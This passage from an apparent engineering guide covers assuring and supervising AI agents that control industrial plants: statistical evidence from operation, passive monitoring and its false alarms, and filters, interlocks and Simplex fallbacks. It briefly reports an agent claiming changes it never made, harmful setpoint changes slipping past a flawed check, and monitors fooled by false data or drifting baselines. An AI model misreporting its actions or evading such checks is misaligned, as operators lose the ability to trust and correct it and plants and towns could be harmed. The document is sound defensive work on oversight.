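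An assessor who already believes that the failure rate is low can require less trouble-free operation. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives an example for driverless cars. The cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than average American drivers. The distance falls to 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90 per cent sure that the cars are 100 times safer than those drivers. However, this reduction depends on a belief much stronger than the claim it helps to support.

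Any remaining doubt also tends to dominate the result. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, takes a system that is 90 per cent likely to have a failure probability of one in ten million and 10 per cent likely to have one of one in a hundred. The average is

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

which is 10,000 times the figure that the assessor thinks most likely.

Bishop and colleagues recommend using the method to decide how fast to expand. A period of safe operation with a small fleet justifies a larger fleet or a longer period, and safe operation at that stage justifies the next expansion. Plants that start an agent on a few cooling units or within a narrow range of setpoints already do something similar, usually without the calculation.

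### One model at a hundred sites

Thirty-four sites running the same agent would collect the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1 in about a year. Engineers routinely pool hardware records this way. Green and Bell give the example of 750 devices that spent ten years in the same conditions and had 14 dangerous failures, a rate of about 0.2 per million hours.

Pooling works well for devices that wear out separately. But copies of one model share the same flaws, so another site adds evidence only if the agent faces different situations there. Suppose 100 waterworks in one region go through three severe storms in a year, and their agents cope every time. If the 300 results were independent, we could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure per storm was below 1 per cent. If success depends only on the storm, all the sites repeat the same three tests, and that upper limit rises to 63 per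 cent. The actual limit is somewhere in between, because the tanks and the towns differ. Salako and Muhammad (2025) note in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect on such results.

How reassuring the pooled figure is also depends on how many sites a person is responsible for. A year without dangerous errors at 100 sites puts the limit at 0.03 such errors per site per year, which may satisfy the owner of one waterworks. For the supplier or a regulator, the same evidence is compatible with an average of three dangerous errors a year across the fleet, which could all happen on the same day if they share a trigger.

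### After an update

All this evidence applies to only one version of the agent in one set of conditions. If a supplier replaces the model every three months, no version spends more than about 2,190 hours at a site. Even if a version makes no dangerous errors in that time, the record can show only that its error rate is no higher than one a month. A hundred sites would collect 219,000 hours per version, still too few to demonstrate SIL 1.

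A new prompt can change a language model's response to any input, so for this purpose it counts as a new version. A change to the plant alters the conditions the agent has to handle, even though the agent stays the same. A larger pump, for example, fills the tank faster and leaves less time to notice a stuck sensor.

It seems wasteful to discard the old record completely, especially if the new version is meant to be better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated what it is still worth. Say the old version had a known PFD of 0.001, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent stands for a version that fails every time:

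0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

A small doubt about the update has made the expected PFD 100 times as high. But a version that always fails is easy to detect. In a similar example, where the assessor is only 99 per cent sure that the old PFD was below 0.001, ten failure-free demands lower the worst-case expected PFD from 0.11 to 0.005, and 1,000 demands lower it to almost exactly 0.001. Further tests don't improve it unless the assessor has some reason to think that the old version might have been perfect.

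Evidence from past operation also loses value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) argues against the usual practice of either keeping all of it or discarding all of it. In the paper's example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer traffic, with 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Its 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. The car's software stays the same and the paper leaves updates to future work, so the 12 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how much evidence still counts after a change of model.

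### Claiming less for the agent

An owner can avoid much of this difficulty by claiming little for the agent and relying on separate protection. Suppose the agent issues 0.1 dangerous commands a year, and the protection has a PFD of 0.01:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 unprotected events a year

or one in 1,000 years. To show this from the agent's record alone would take 3,000 clean years. With the protection, the owner only has to show that dangerous commands occur less than once in ten years, which takes 30.

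Thirty years is still a long time for software that changes every few months. The assumed rate is only just outside the SIL 1 band for continuous use, so it is more demanding than it looks. After three trouble-free years, the owner could claim that the agent issues at most one dangerous command a year, and therefore that there is at most one unprotected event in 100 years.

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD also gives the wrong accident rate if the agent relies on the protection often. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the proof-test interval should be far below 1. With a yearly test, this product is 0.1 in the first example, which is acceptable, but 10 for an agent that issues ten dangerous commands a year. For that agent, multiplying by the PFD would predict an accident every ten years, but the protection fails less often than that. A PFD of 0.01 with yearly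 tests corresponds to 0.02 hidden failures a year, or one in 50 years. After a hidden failure, the next dangerous command will usually come before the next proof test, so nearly every hidden failure leads to an accident, and accidents happen about once in 55 years. Green and Bell therefore recommend judging protection that faces frequent demands by its failures per hour. Here, 0.02 a year is 2.3 per million hours, which is SIL 1.

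A shared cause of failure does similar damage even when demands are rare. Suppose one in ten of the agent's dangerous commands has a cause that also disables the protection, such as a faulty sensor that both of them use or an intruder who has reached both. The rate of unprotected events becomes

0.1 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.011

a year, or one in about 92 years instead of 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so buying a better switch would hardly help.

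Testing can't establish whether two safeguards are independent when the claimed failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that vote once a second, each with a one in a million chance of error per run. If the errors are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, the chance of failure in any hour could be as high as 1 per cent. Finding out whether the errors are independent would take as long as testing the whole system.

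Engineers instead have to argue from the design that the agent and its safeguard will fail independently. This is fairly easy for a float switch with its own wiring, which responds to the water level whatever the agent does. It is much harder when a second AI model checks the first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite experiments in which combining programs written by separate teams improved reliability much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. One explanation, which they take from earlier work, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Two models trained on similar data may well have more in common than two teams of programmers.

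## How can an agent be monitored without interfering with the plant?

Every calculation based on an operating record assumes that someone noticed the agent's errors. Plants already produce most of the data needed to detect them, including network messages, sensor readings and stored commands. Observing these signals passively avoids the accidents that scans can cause. Collecting the data is fairly easy, but deciding which of the agent's decisions a person should review is harder, because an agent that acts once a minute makes more than half a million decisions a year.

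### From the cable to an outside monitor

The best place to monitor the tank's agent is the cable between the agent and the PLC, which carries every command the agent sends. A network tap is a small device in the cable that copies the traffic and lets the original through. A technician has to unplug the cable to fit one, so owners usually wait for a planned outage. The alternative is a SPAN port, a spare socket to which a network switch sends copies of its traffic. This needs no new device in the cable, but the switch has to do the copying. Stouffer and colleagues warn that both methods, especially SPAN ports, can affect the control system's performance. They also note that plants typically put their network sensors between the control network and the business network. A sensor there would miss an agent that runs inside the plant and sends nothing across that boundary.

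The copied traffic then needs interpreting. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, recorded more than 200 gigabytes of traffic at a working US water utility with over 100 controllers. Of the signals they extracted, 91.5 per cent never changed and only 3.2 per cent varied continuously, as a water level does. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) points out that messages carrying process values are mixed with diagnostic and other messages. A message may contain the number 287 without indicating that it is the tank's level in centimetres. The owner can look up the meaning in the PLC's documentation, but an outside supplier may have to infer it. If the traffic is encrypted, the owner has to collect the data before encryption or after decryption.

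The historian is easier to use because it stores readings with names and units. It may save a value only every few minutes, though, so a monitor works best with both sources.

Both streams can go to a monitor outside the plant network. If the monitor fetched the data itself, it would need an open path through the firewall and a password for the historian, and an intruder who took over the monitor would gain both. CISA and its partners prefer that the plant send the data out, because the AI system is then "not a persistent attack path into OT".

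A data diode enforces one-way communication in hardware. The plant's side typically has only a light source and the outside only a light sensor, so nothing can travel back, not even a confirmation that a message arrived. The sender therefore numbers its messages so that the monitor can detect gaps. It also sends one every minute, even when nothing has happened, so that the monitor can recognize a broken link when messages stop.

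The diode only ensures that the monitor doesn't add another way into the plant. It does not protect the plant from the agent, which needs its own path for commands.

### What to record

CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. The logged inputs should be the exact values that the agent received. If a reading arrived late and the historian later filled the gap, an engineer who replays the historian's version is testing the agent on data it didn't have at the time.

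For a language-model agent, the log should also include the instructions in force, the exact model version, and every tool call with its values and result. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a bad decision came from the current model or the one the supplier replaced last month. The program that carries out the tool calls should write this log, because the model may report changes it never made, as the air-conditioning agent did. The model's written reasoning is worth keeping, but it is an incomplete guide to how the model reached its decision.

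The agent also needs its own identity. People in a plant often share one login, and Stouffer and colleagues note that this makes unusual behaviour on the account harder to recognise. If the agent used the same login, an investigator could not tell whether the agent or a person had opened a valve. CISA and its partners advise logging the AI system's actions under a separate identity from those of people and ordinary machines.

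The agent's clock also has to match the plant's. Suppose an alarm sounds at 12:00 and the agent responds at 12:01, but its clock is two minutes slow. The log shows the response at 11:59, before the alarm, so the agent appears to have caused it.

### Three tests

The simplest test compares each value with fixed limits:

alarm if value < lower limit or value > upper limit

For the tank, an alarm might sound if the level leaves the range of 2 to 4 metres, or if the agent's setpoint leaves the range of 2 to 3.5 metres. An operator can understand such an alarm immediately. But if the level sensor sticks at 2.5 metres, its reading stays within the limits while the water rises.

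A comparison with a physical model can catch this fault. Urbina and colleagues predict a tank's level from the water that flows in and out, using the same equation as the tank simulator:

predicted level = last reading + (inflow − outflow) × time / floor area

error = reading − predicted level

alarm if |error| > threshold

With the pump delivering 60 cubic metres an hour and the town drawing 50, the level should rise by 8.3 millimetres a minute. The stuck reading does not rise, so the error is 8.3 millimetres every minute. Suppose the errors in normal operation average 3 millimetres in size and follow a bell curve. A threshold of 20 millimetres would almost never cause a false alarm, but would never catch the stuck sensor. A threshold of 8 millimetres would catch it within a minute, but would also cause about 48 false alarms on a normal day.

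A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, gets round this by adding up small errors:

new sum = max(0, old sum + |error| − allowance)

alarm if new sum > threshold

The allowance is somewhat larger than the average normal error, so in normal operation the sum keeps falling back to zero. With an allowance of 5 millimetres, the stuck sensor adds 3.3 millimetres to the sum each minute, and the sum passes a threshold of 20 millimetres after seven minutes. The water takes four hours to rise from 2.5 metres to the upper switch, so the operator has plenty of time to respond.

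Urbina and colleagues compared tests with the same number of false alarms and found that cumulative-sum (CUSUM) tests limit how far a reading can stray unnoticed better than tests of single readings do. But on their real tank, keeping undetected errors too small to cause an overflow meant a false alarm about every 170 minutes. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem.

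Some faults are too slow for this version of the test to detect. If the reading falls behind by 1 millimetre a minute, the average size of the errors hardly changes, yet after a day the reading is 1.44 metres too low. Adding up the errors with their signs helps, because random errors then cancel out, leaving the steady one. The accuracy of the flow meters then limits how small a drift the test can detect, because a 1 per cent error in the pump's measured flow looks the same as a drift of 0.5 millimetres a minute.

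The monitor can also detect drift in the agent. If the agent predicts the energy use of each setting, as the cooling agent of Luo and colleagues did, the monitor can add up the differences between predicted and measured use. If the agent makes no predictions, the monitor can add up the differences between its commands and those an ordinary controller would have given. A growing sum shows that something has changed, but an engineer still has to find out whether it was the agent or the plant.

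### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the agent makes one decision a minute, or 525,600 a year, and ten of them are harmful. The monitor detects 95 per cent of the harmful decisions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the others. In a year, that gives

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 525,590 × 0.001 ≈ 526

share of alarms that are true = 9.5 / (9.5 + 526) ≈ 1.8 per cent

The staff would investigate about ten alarms a week and find a real problem every five or six weeks. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only one in 55,000 harmless decisions.

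Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the average time between false alarms, about 17 hours here, because a percentage can mislead. If the monitor made a judgement every second instead of every minute, the same false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 86 false alarms a day.

Published detection scores can also mislead because the recordings behind them contain far more anomalies than a real plant does. SWaT is a widely used data set from a small water-treatment plant built for research. According to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), anomalies take up 12.1 per cent of its test recording. On that recording, 99 per cent of the alarms from the monitor in the example would be correct.

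### When normal operation changes

The example also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1 per cent. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, show that such an assumption can be badly wrong. They studied five detectors on SWaT and two similar data sets: WADI, from a water-distribution network, and HAI, from a rig that combines real equipment with simulated power generation. Each detector learned from a recording of normal operation. The researchers put the detectors' errors on a common scale and set each threshold so that 1 per cent of the normal training data exceeded it.

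In the later SWaT recording, four of the five detectors exceeded their thresholds during 78 to 80 per cent of normal operation. At one judgement a minute, that is more than 1,100 false alarms a day for each detector. The fifth, GeCo, exceeded its threshold only 1.3 per cent of the time. The false alarm rate therefore depends on the model as well as the plant, but the study does not identify what had physically changed in the plant.

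One remedy is to keep updating the definition of normal. Shi and colleagues tried this with a moving 12-hour window. They measured the probability that a detector scores a random moment during an attack higher than a random normal moment, which would be 50 per cent for guessing. Updating raised this probability from between 45 and 58 per cent to between 77 and 79 per cent for three detectors on WADI, but lowered it from 89 to 52 per cent for GeCo on SWaT. Updates can absorb a long attack into the definition of normal, and one attack in SWaT lasts ten hours.

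Updating only when a screening rule selected a recording for it worked better on average (81 per cent) than always updating (76) or never updating (75). But the rule used the whole recording, including hours of data a live monitor would not yet have received. It also did poorly in a small trial on chemical batch processes, where updating improved results on only 5 of the 17 recordings it selected.

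Monitoring an AI agent poses the same dilemma. A monitor with a fixed definition of normal may raise constant alarms after the plant replaces a pump, while one that relearns the definition every night may gradually come to classify worse behavior by the agent as normal. A reasonable compromise is to keep the original definition, compare each proposed update with it, and have an engineer approve the update.

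The data used to define normal behavior may be flawed too. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) mixed attack data into the supposedly normal SWaT data used to train eleven detectors. Performance fell most for detectors that judge a reading by its distance from similar past readings, and a good score with clean data did not predict which detectors would still perform well with contaminated data. A plant that trains its monitor on an agent's first months of work risks the same problem, because any early mistakes become part of the monitor's baseline.

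### Faults in the data sets

SWaT has several known weaknesses. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) counts 35 attack periods in it, which last about 15 hours in total. The longest lasts ten hours, so a detector that caught only that attack would score about 66 per cent while missing the other 34 attacks. Some studies also use a scoring rule called point adjustment, which credits a detector with a whole attack if it flags any moment of it, so a single alarm can count as ten hours of successful detection.

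The normal readings of the plant's chemical analysers shift by 18 standard deviations between recordings, so *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* leaves the analysers out of training. Ozbek and colleagues removed seven other signals because those signals never changed. For ten of their eleven detectors, they drew the training and test data from the same pooled recordings. This is convenient for comparing detectors, but it hides the change over time that caused so many false alarms in the study by Shi and colleagues.

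Better data is slowly appearing. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) reports that for years the only openly available chemical-process data came from the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) has since added recordings from laboratory and pilot plants and from a running process at the chemical company BASF. However, the SWaT, WADI and HAI datasets record attacks on conventionally controlled equipment. A detector that scores well on them can recognise those attacks, but an AI agent's mistakes may look different.

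### Alarms that people can use

Requiring two different tests to agree can reduce false alarms. If two monitors like the one in the example made their mistakes independently, they would agree on nine of the ten harmful decisions a year and on one false alarm about every two years. In practice, an unusual but harmless event, such as a burst of demand from the town, may trigger both. If a tenth of one monitor's false alarms also trigger the other, about 53 false alarms a year remain, and 15 per cent of the joint alarms are true, which is still eight times the original share.

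The operator also needs to know what an alarm means. An operator who sees "Level reading has not risen although 10 cubic metres an hour are accumulating" knows to check the sensor, but one who sees "anomaly score 0.97" does not. *GeCos Replacing Experts* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents GeCo, which is designed to make alarms understandable by automatically deriving a model of the process that people can follow.

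Language models have so far done poorly as monitors of this kind. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, tried one on SWaT. Monitoring the whole plant needed more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory they had. When the model monitored single parts of the process, it raised alarms almost constantly, except on one part whose readings varied little. The researchers could not tell why it raised the alarms.

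The monitor can alert the operator at once if the water is likely to reach the upper switch, and save minor oddities in the agent's behaviour for an engineer's weekly review. This limits the number of alarms that operators have to deal with during an upset. Alarms also have to allow for the time it takes someone to respond, and Stouffer and colleagues point out that many sites have no permanent staff. If the nearest operator is half an hour away and the water is rising by half a metre an hour, it will rise another 0.25 metres before they arrive, so an alarm after 4.25 metres would be too late.

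Monitoring tools take time to tune. Stouffer and colleagues recommend testing network sensors away from the plant first, then running them in a learning mode on real traffic. But a plant has few recorded failures to check the settings against. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that detectors trained on examples of attacks need many of them, and that detectors trained only on normal data are hard to configure. Engineers can produce some of the missing examples by feeding the agent false readings on a test rig and recording its commands.

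### What passive monitoring misses

Like a shadow run, passive monitoring cannot show how the agent would handle an emergency that has not occurred. During an emergency, a monitor trained on normal operation may not help much, because the correct response differs from its training data as much as a mistake would. For example, it could raise the same alarm whether the agent stops the pump abruptly to prevent an overflow or for no reason.

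False sensor data can mislead the monitor as well as the agent unless the monitor can check the data independently, for example with a second, separately wired level sensor or a small test signal that reveals when readings are recorded rather than live.

A command can look normal on the network and still be wrong for the physical process, and Lenz and colleagues note that detectors usually watch only one of the two. Suppose the agent lowers the tank's setpoint to 2.1 metres to save electricity. The command comes from the right identity at a usual time, in the correct format and within the limits, and on most nights it is sensible. But if the power company has announced a cut for the next morning, the tank should be full, and the lower setpoint could leave the town without water. To recognise the mistake, a monitor would need the notice of the power cut as well as the plant's data. Watching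 only the process would not reveal the mistake in time, because the level would follow the setpoint exactly as the physical model predicts.

A monitor behind a one-way link cannot send commands to the plant, so even a correct alarm is useful only if a person reads it and acts in time. With the stuck level sensor, that person has almost four hours. But in a process that can overheat within two minutes, a harmful command has to be blocked before it reaches the equipment.

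## What can stop a dangerous command before it reaches the equipment?

A command from the tank's agent can pass through several kinds of protection on its way to the pump. Fixed limits reject values that are never acceptable. Interlocks block an action while some condition makes it dangerous. A command filter calculates how the command would affect the process, and blocks or changes the command if the result would be unsafe. The safety instrumented system backs up all of these and responds only to the water level, regardless of any command.

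### Limits and interlocks

The simplest protection is a permitted range. For example, the PLC might accept only setpoints between 2 and 3.5 metres. It can also limit the rate of change, for example to 10 centimetres every ten minutes. Without that limit, an agent could switch the setpoint between 2 and 3.5 metres every minute and wear out the pump, even though both values are within the range. These limits belong in the PLC, or in a program between the agent and the PLC. Writing them into a language model's instructions is not enough, because the model may not follow them.

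The air-conditioning agent in *Narrow and Deep* can change setpoints only through a program of this kind. The program checks in turn whether the agent may write to that address, whether the value is in range, whether a person has recently changed anything on the plant, and whether the change meets a further guard condition. The check for human changes helps stop the agent from undoing an operator's work a minute later.

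An interlock blocks or forces an action depending on the state of the equipment. For example, it might prevent a pump from starting while its inlet valve is closed. In the simulated acetone plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, one interlock cuts the reactor's heating and starts emergency cooling at 348 kelvin (75 °C). Nobody can reset it until the temperature is below 345 kelvin, which keeps it from switching on and off near the threshold. When the reactor's pressure first gets too high, another interlock stops the heating and opens the vents but leaves the feed running, because the incoming liquid absorbs heat.

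A command within its permitted range can still push the process past its safe limits. Running the pump at full speed is sensible when the water is at 2.5 metres and dangerous when it is at 3.9. A filter has to check the state of the process to tell these cases apart.

### The Simplex design

Simplex is an arrangement that lets an untrusted controller run a process only while a trusted one could still take over safely. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is complex and gives the best performance. A simpler secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions the secondary controller could handle.

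In a plant, the agent is the untrusted controller. The trusted one is a fallback controller simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module, which they also have to verify, chooses between the two at every step:

1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The decision module calculates the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the fallback controller could keep the process within its limits from that state, the command goes through.
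4. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

The decision module has to switch while recovery is still possible, before the process reaches its limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car moving at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

Suppose a second, smaller tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and walls 5 metres high, and the water should stay below 4 metres. The agent directly controls a valve that lets in up to 0.15 cubic metres a second, while 0.05 flows out. With the valve fully open, the level rises by 1 centimetre a second. The fallback controller closes the valve, but this takes effect only after 30 seconds. The water rises another 30 centimetres in that time, so the fallback controller has to take over before the level reaches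 3.7 metres. At 3.8 metres with the valve fully open, the water is still within the limit, but the fallback controller can no longer keep it below 4.

The decision module also needs a margin for the time between its checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set it, which is to multiply the fastest possible change by the length of a time step. If the module checks every 10 seconds, then

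switching level = 4 − 0.01 × (30 + 10) = 3.6 metres

Engineers don't have to verify the agent for this to work. Hobbs and colleagues point out that they also don't have to repeat the verification when someone changes the untrusted controller. This is a considerable advantage with a language model, because every update makes its earlier operating record less useful as evidence. A worse model would still cause more switches to the fallback controller, which has to work each time.

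### Slowing down before the limit

Switching between two controllers can wear out valves and pumps, because control may pass back and forth many times near the boundary. A control-barrier function allows a gentler filter that reduces a command only as far as necessary.

The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive while the process is safe and zero at the limit. For the tank, h is the distance between the water and the 4-metre mark. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

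dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a constant that the engineer chooses. With α = 0.01 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 1 per cent of its current size each second. The water can therefore rise quickly when it is far below the limit, but only slowly when it is close.

Suppose the level is 3.8 metres, so h is 0.2. The margin may shrink by at most 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 metres a second. It shrinks at the rate at which the water rises, which is the difference between inflow and outflow divided by the floor area:

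(inflow − 0.05) / 10 ≤ 0.002

inflow ≤ 0.07 cubic metres a second

If the agent asks for 0.06, the filter passes the command unchanged. If the agent asks for 0.15, the filter reduces it to 0.07. The same calculation gives the maximum at other levels:

| Water level | Maximum inflow (m³/s) |
|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 0.15 |
| 3.5 m | 0.10 |
| 3.8 m | 0.07 |
| 3.9 m | 0.06 |
| 4.0 m | 0.05 |

Even if the agent always asks for the maximum, the water never reaches 4 metres. Starting from 3.8 metres, it would be at 3.99 metres after five minutes.

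The filter has to recalculate often, because if it let the agent hold an inflow of 0.07 for five minutes, the water would rise by 60 centimetres and pass the limit. With this α, any interval under 100 seconds is short enough. The calculation assumes that the valve responds at once. For a valve with a 30-second delay, the filter would have to use the water level predicted for 30 seconds ahead.

### A stuck outlet and a stuck sensor

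Suppose the outlet jams shut while the water is at 3.8 metres. If a flow meter detects the jam, the filter cuts the maximum inflow from 0.07 to 0.02, and the water stays below the limit. But if the filter's calculation still includes an outflow of 0.05, it still allows 0.07, and an agent that always takes the maximum pushes the level past 4 metres after 34 seconds.

The filter still does some good in this case. As the level reading climbs, the permitted inflow keeps falling, and the water gradually approaches 4.5 metres without passing it. The error in the flow has in effect raised the limit by

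0.05 / (10 × 0.01) = 0.5 metres

A wrong level reading is worse. If the sensor sticks at 3.8 metres, the filter allows 0.07 indefinitely. With the outlet working normally, the water rises by 2 millimetres a second, passes 4 metres after 100 seconds and overflows the walls after ten minutes. If both faults occur together, the tank overflows in less than three minutes.

The Simplex calculation has the same weakness. With the outlet shut and the valve fully open, the water rises by 1.5 centimetres a second instead of 1. Switching at 3.6 metres is then too late, and the level can reach 4.2 metres. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha write in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so a Simplex design made for the healthy system may not work.

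This is why the tank still needs a separate high-level trip as part of its safety instrumented system. A float switch at 4.3 metres, with its own wiring, closes a second valve in the supply pipe. The water would reach the switch about two minutes after the outlet jammed, or about four minutes after the level sensor stuck. In both cases, 70 centimetres of wall would remain above the water. The trip needs no estimate of the outflow and no information about the agent. However, it is a poor substitute for a filter in daily operation because it cuts off the supply completely.

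An interlock can trip correctly and still fail because the equipment can't carry out its command. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, an interlock may command a vent to open fully when a fault keeps the vent from opening more than a fifth of the way.

### Filters in simulated power grids

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested a filter meant for language-model agents on a standard model of a small grid with 20 lines. The permitted commands were to change a generator's output, open a line, cut off some customers or do nothing. The filter calculated the power flows that would follow each command, then checked that the grid stayed connected and that lines, generators and customer cutoffs stayed within their limits. A program that proposed commands at random stood in for the language model, and in 500 simulated attacks it proposed 421 unsafe commands.

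| Check | Unsafe commands released |
|---|---|
| Format and numerical range | 421 |
| Search for suspicious text | 210 |
| Calculation of the physical effect | 0 |

All 421 commands had a valid format and values in range, so format and range checks stopped none of them. The zero in the last row is weak evidence for the filter, because Rafy used the same model of the grid to decide which commands were unsafe and to filter them. Any filter built this way would score zero unless it had programming errors.

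A second experiment gave the filter wrong data. This is the share of unsafe commands that it then released:

| Size of the error | Customers' demand wrong by up to this much | Real line capacity lower than recorded by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand partly cancel out across the grid, but if every line is weaker than recorded, every calculation will be too optimistic. The filter blocked no safe commands in either experiment, so an owner could tighten the recorded limits somewhat, although tightening them too far would block useful commands too.

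Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, filtered the commands of agents trained by reinforcement learning. The filter simulated one step ahead and replaced any command that would overload a line with no action. In tests that began with a line failure, the grid could run for at most 200 steps:

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line load (limit = 1) | Commands blocked per run |
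|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50 | 1.21 | – |
| Agent with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The filter tripled the survival time, but the peak load still averaged 14 per cent above the limit, probably because the line failure had already overloaded other lines and doing nothing does not relieve an overload. The two-level agent, which chose from a restricted set of changes to the network, rarely needed the filter. In normal operation, the agent survived longer with the filter than without it and earned about a third more reward. These results are tentative because the paper is an unfinished draft, with instructions for missing figures still in the text, and the stress tests cover only 20 runs.

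### What filters cost

Filters can reduce performance badly when their assumptions fail. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on one simulated robot with a speed limit, a barrier filter lowered the violation rate only from 97.9 to 82.8 per cent, while the reward fell by 70 per cent. The allowance for errors in the filter's model was larger than the usual distance to the limit, which left the filter inactive most of the time.

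In another of the paper's tests, an agent trained to respect its limits did better than the filtered one, with a violation rate of 3.3 per cent. But training alone gives weaker assurance. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that such training keeps the average number of violations below a threshold but doesn't rule out any single one. An average of 0.01 overflows a day would still mean three or four a year.

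The two methods also work together. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) applies the filter during training, so that the agent learns to get good results despite the corrections. However, the agent may come to rely on the filter, which would make it more dangerous if the filter failed.

Operators may switch off a filter that intervenes needlessly. Hobbs and colleagues describe the F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system, which in 2016 saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn. During its development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The developers therefore aimed for the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. A plant can seldom leave so little time, but its operators may feel the same way about false interventions. CISA and its partners list bypassing safety processes among the main risks of AI in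 OT.

### If nobody knows the safe range

Unlike the tank, which has one obvious limit, a chemical reactor may have a safe region that depends on temperature, pressure and several concentrations at once, and nobody may have mapped it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma for Simplex. If engineers overestimate the region from which the fallback controller can recover, the system is unsafe. If they underestimate it, control switches too early and the plant loses much of the benefit of the agent.

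The filter can work without the whole map by simulating the fallback controller from the one state that the proposed command would lead to. It accepts the command if the simulated process stays within its limits and ends in a condition known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that this is often feasible for systems too complex to map. But the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs, and it has to include any fault that is present. In Alhazmi's experiment, the check that approved Sonnet-5's harmful setpoint changes simulated a plant with no faults.

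Another safeguard is to require evidence for each command. Vyas and Mercangöz tested a filter that requires the agent to cite current measurements from a trusted log, name the hazard, and show that the procedure and the plant's operating mode permit the action. The agent's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. This filter needs no model of the process, but a well-documented command can still be harmful, so they added an optional 30-minute simulation. It measures the distance to the nearest protective limit on a scale from 1 (normal operation) to 0 (at the limit). The filter rejects a command if it would cross a limit or make the smallest margin more than 0.2 lower than it would be with no action.

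If neither method is practical, the owner can start with the range in which the plant has already run and widen it slowly.

### Harmless commands that add up to harm

Many filters judge commands one at a time. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a filter that protects equipment for trapped-ion experiments. It caps the power of radio signals but does not check whether a sequence of commands makes sense. Rafy did not test sequences either.

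A barrier filter is better in this respect, because it recalculates from the current level at every step. If its data are right, no sequence of permitted inflows can take the water above 4 metres. But it protects only against the hazard that h describes. Suppose a pump's motor tolerates six starts an hour and the agent starts it every five minutes. Each start is harmless on its own and the water stays within its limit, but the motor burns out. A counter that blocks the seventh start in an hour would prevent this, but engineers can add such counters only for the cumulative harms they think of.

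### Many sites at the same moment

A filter at one waterworks has no data on the others. Suppose 2,000 waterworks each use the same agent to run a 100-kilowatt pump, and the price of electricity drops at midnight. If all the agents start their pumps within a minute, demand on the grid jumps by 200 megawatts, even though every command is within its local limits.

If each site waits a random time of up to half an hour, the same starts add only about 7 megawatts a minute. An ordinary random-number generator should set the delay, not the model, because copies of one model may well pick the same minute. This works for routine actions, but if all 2,000 agents misread the same storm warning and empty their tanks, a delay only spreads out the mistake. A central limit on how many sites may act at once could contain it, but a fault or an intruder in the central system could then affect every site.

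### Delay

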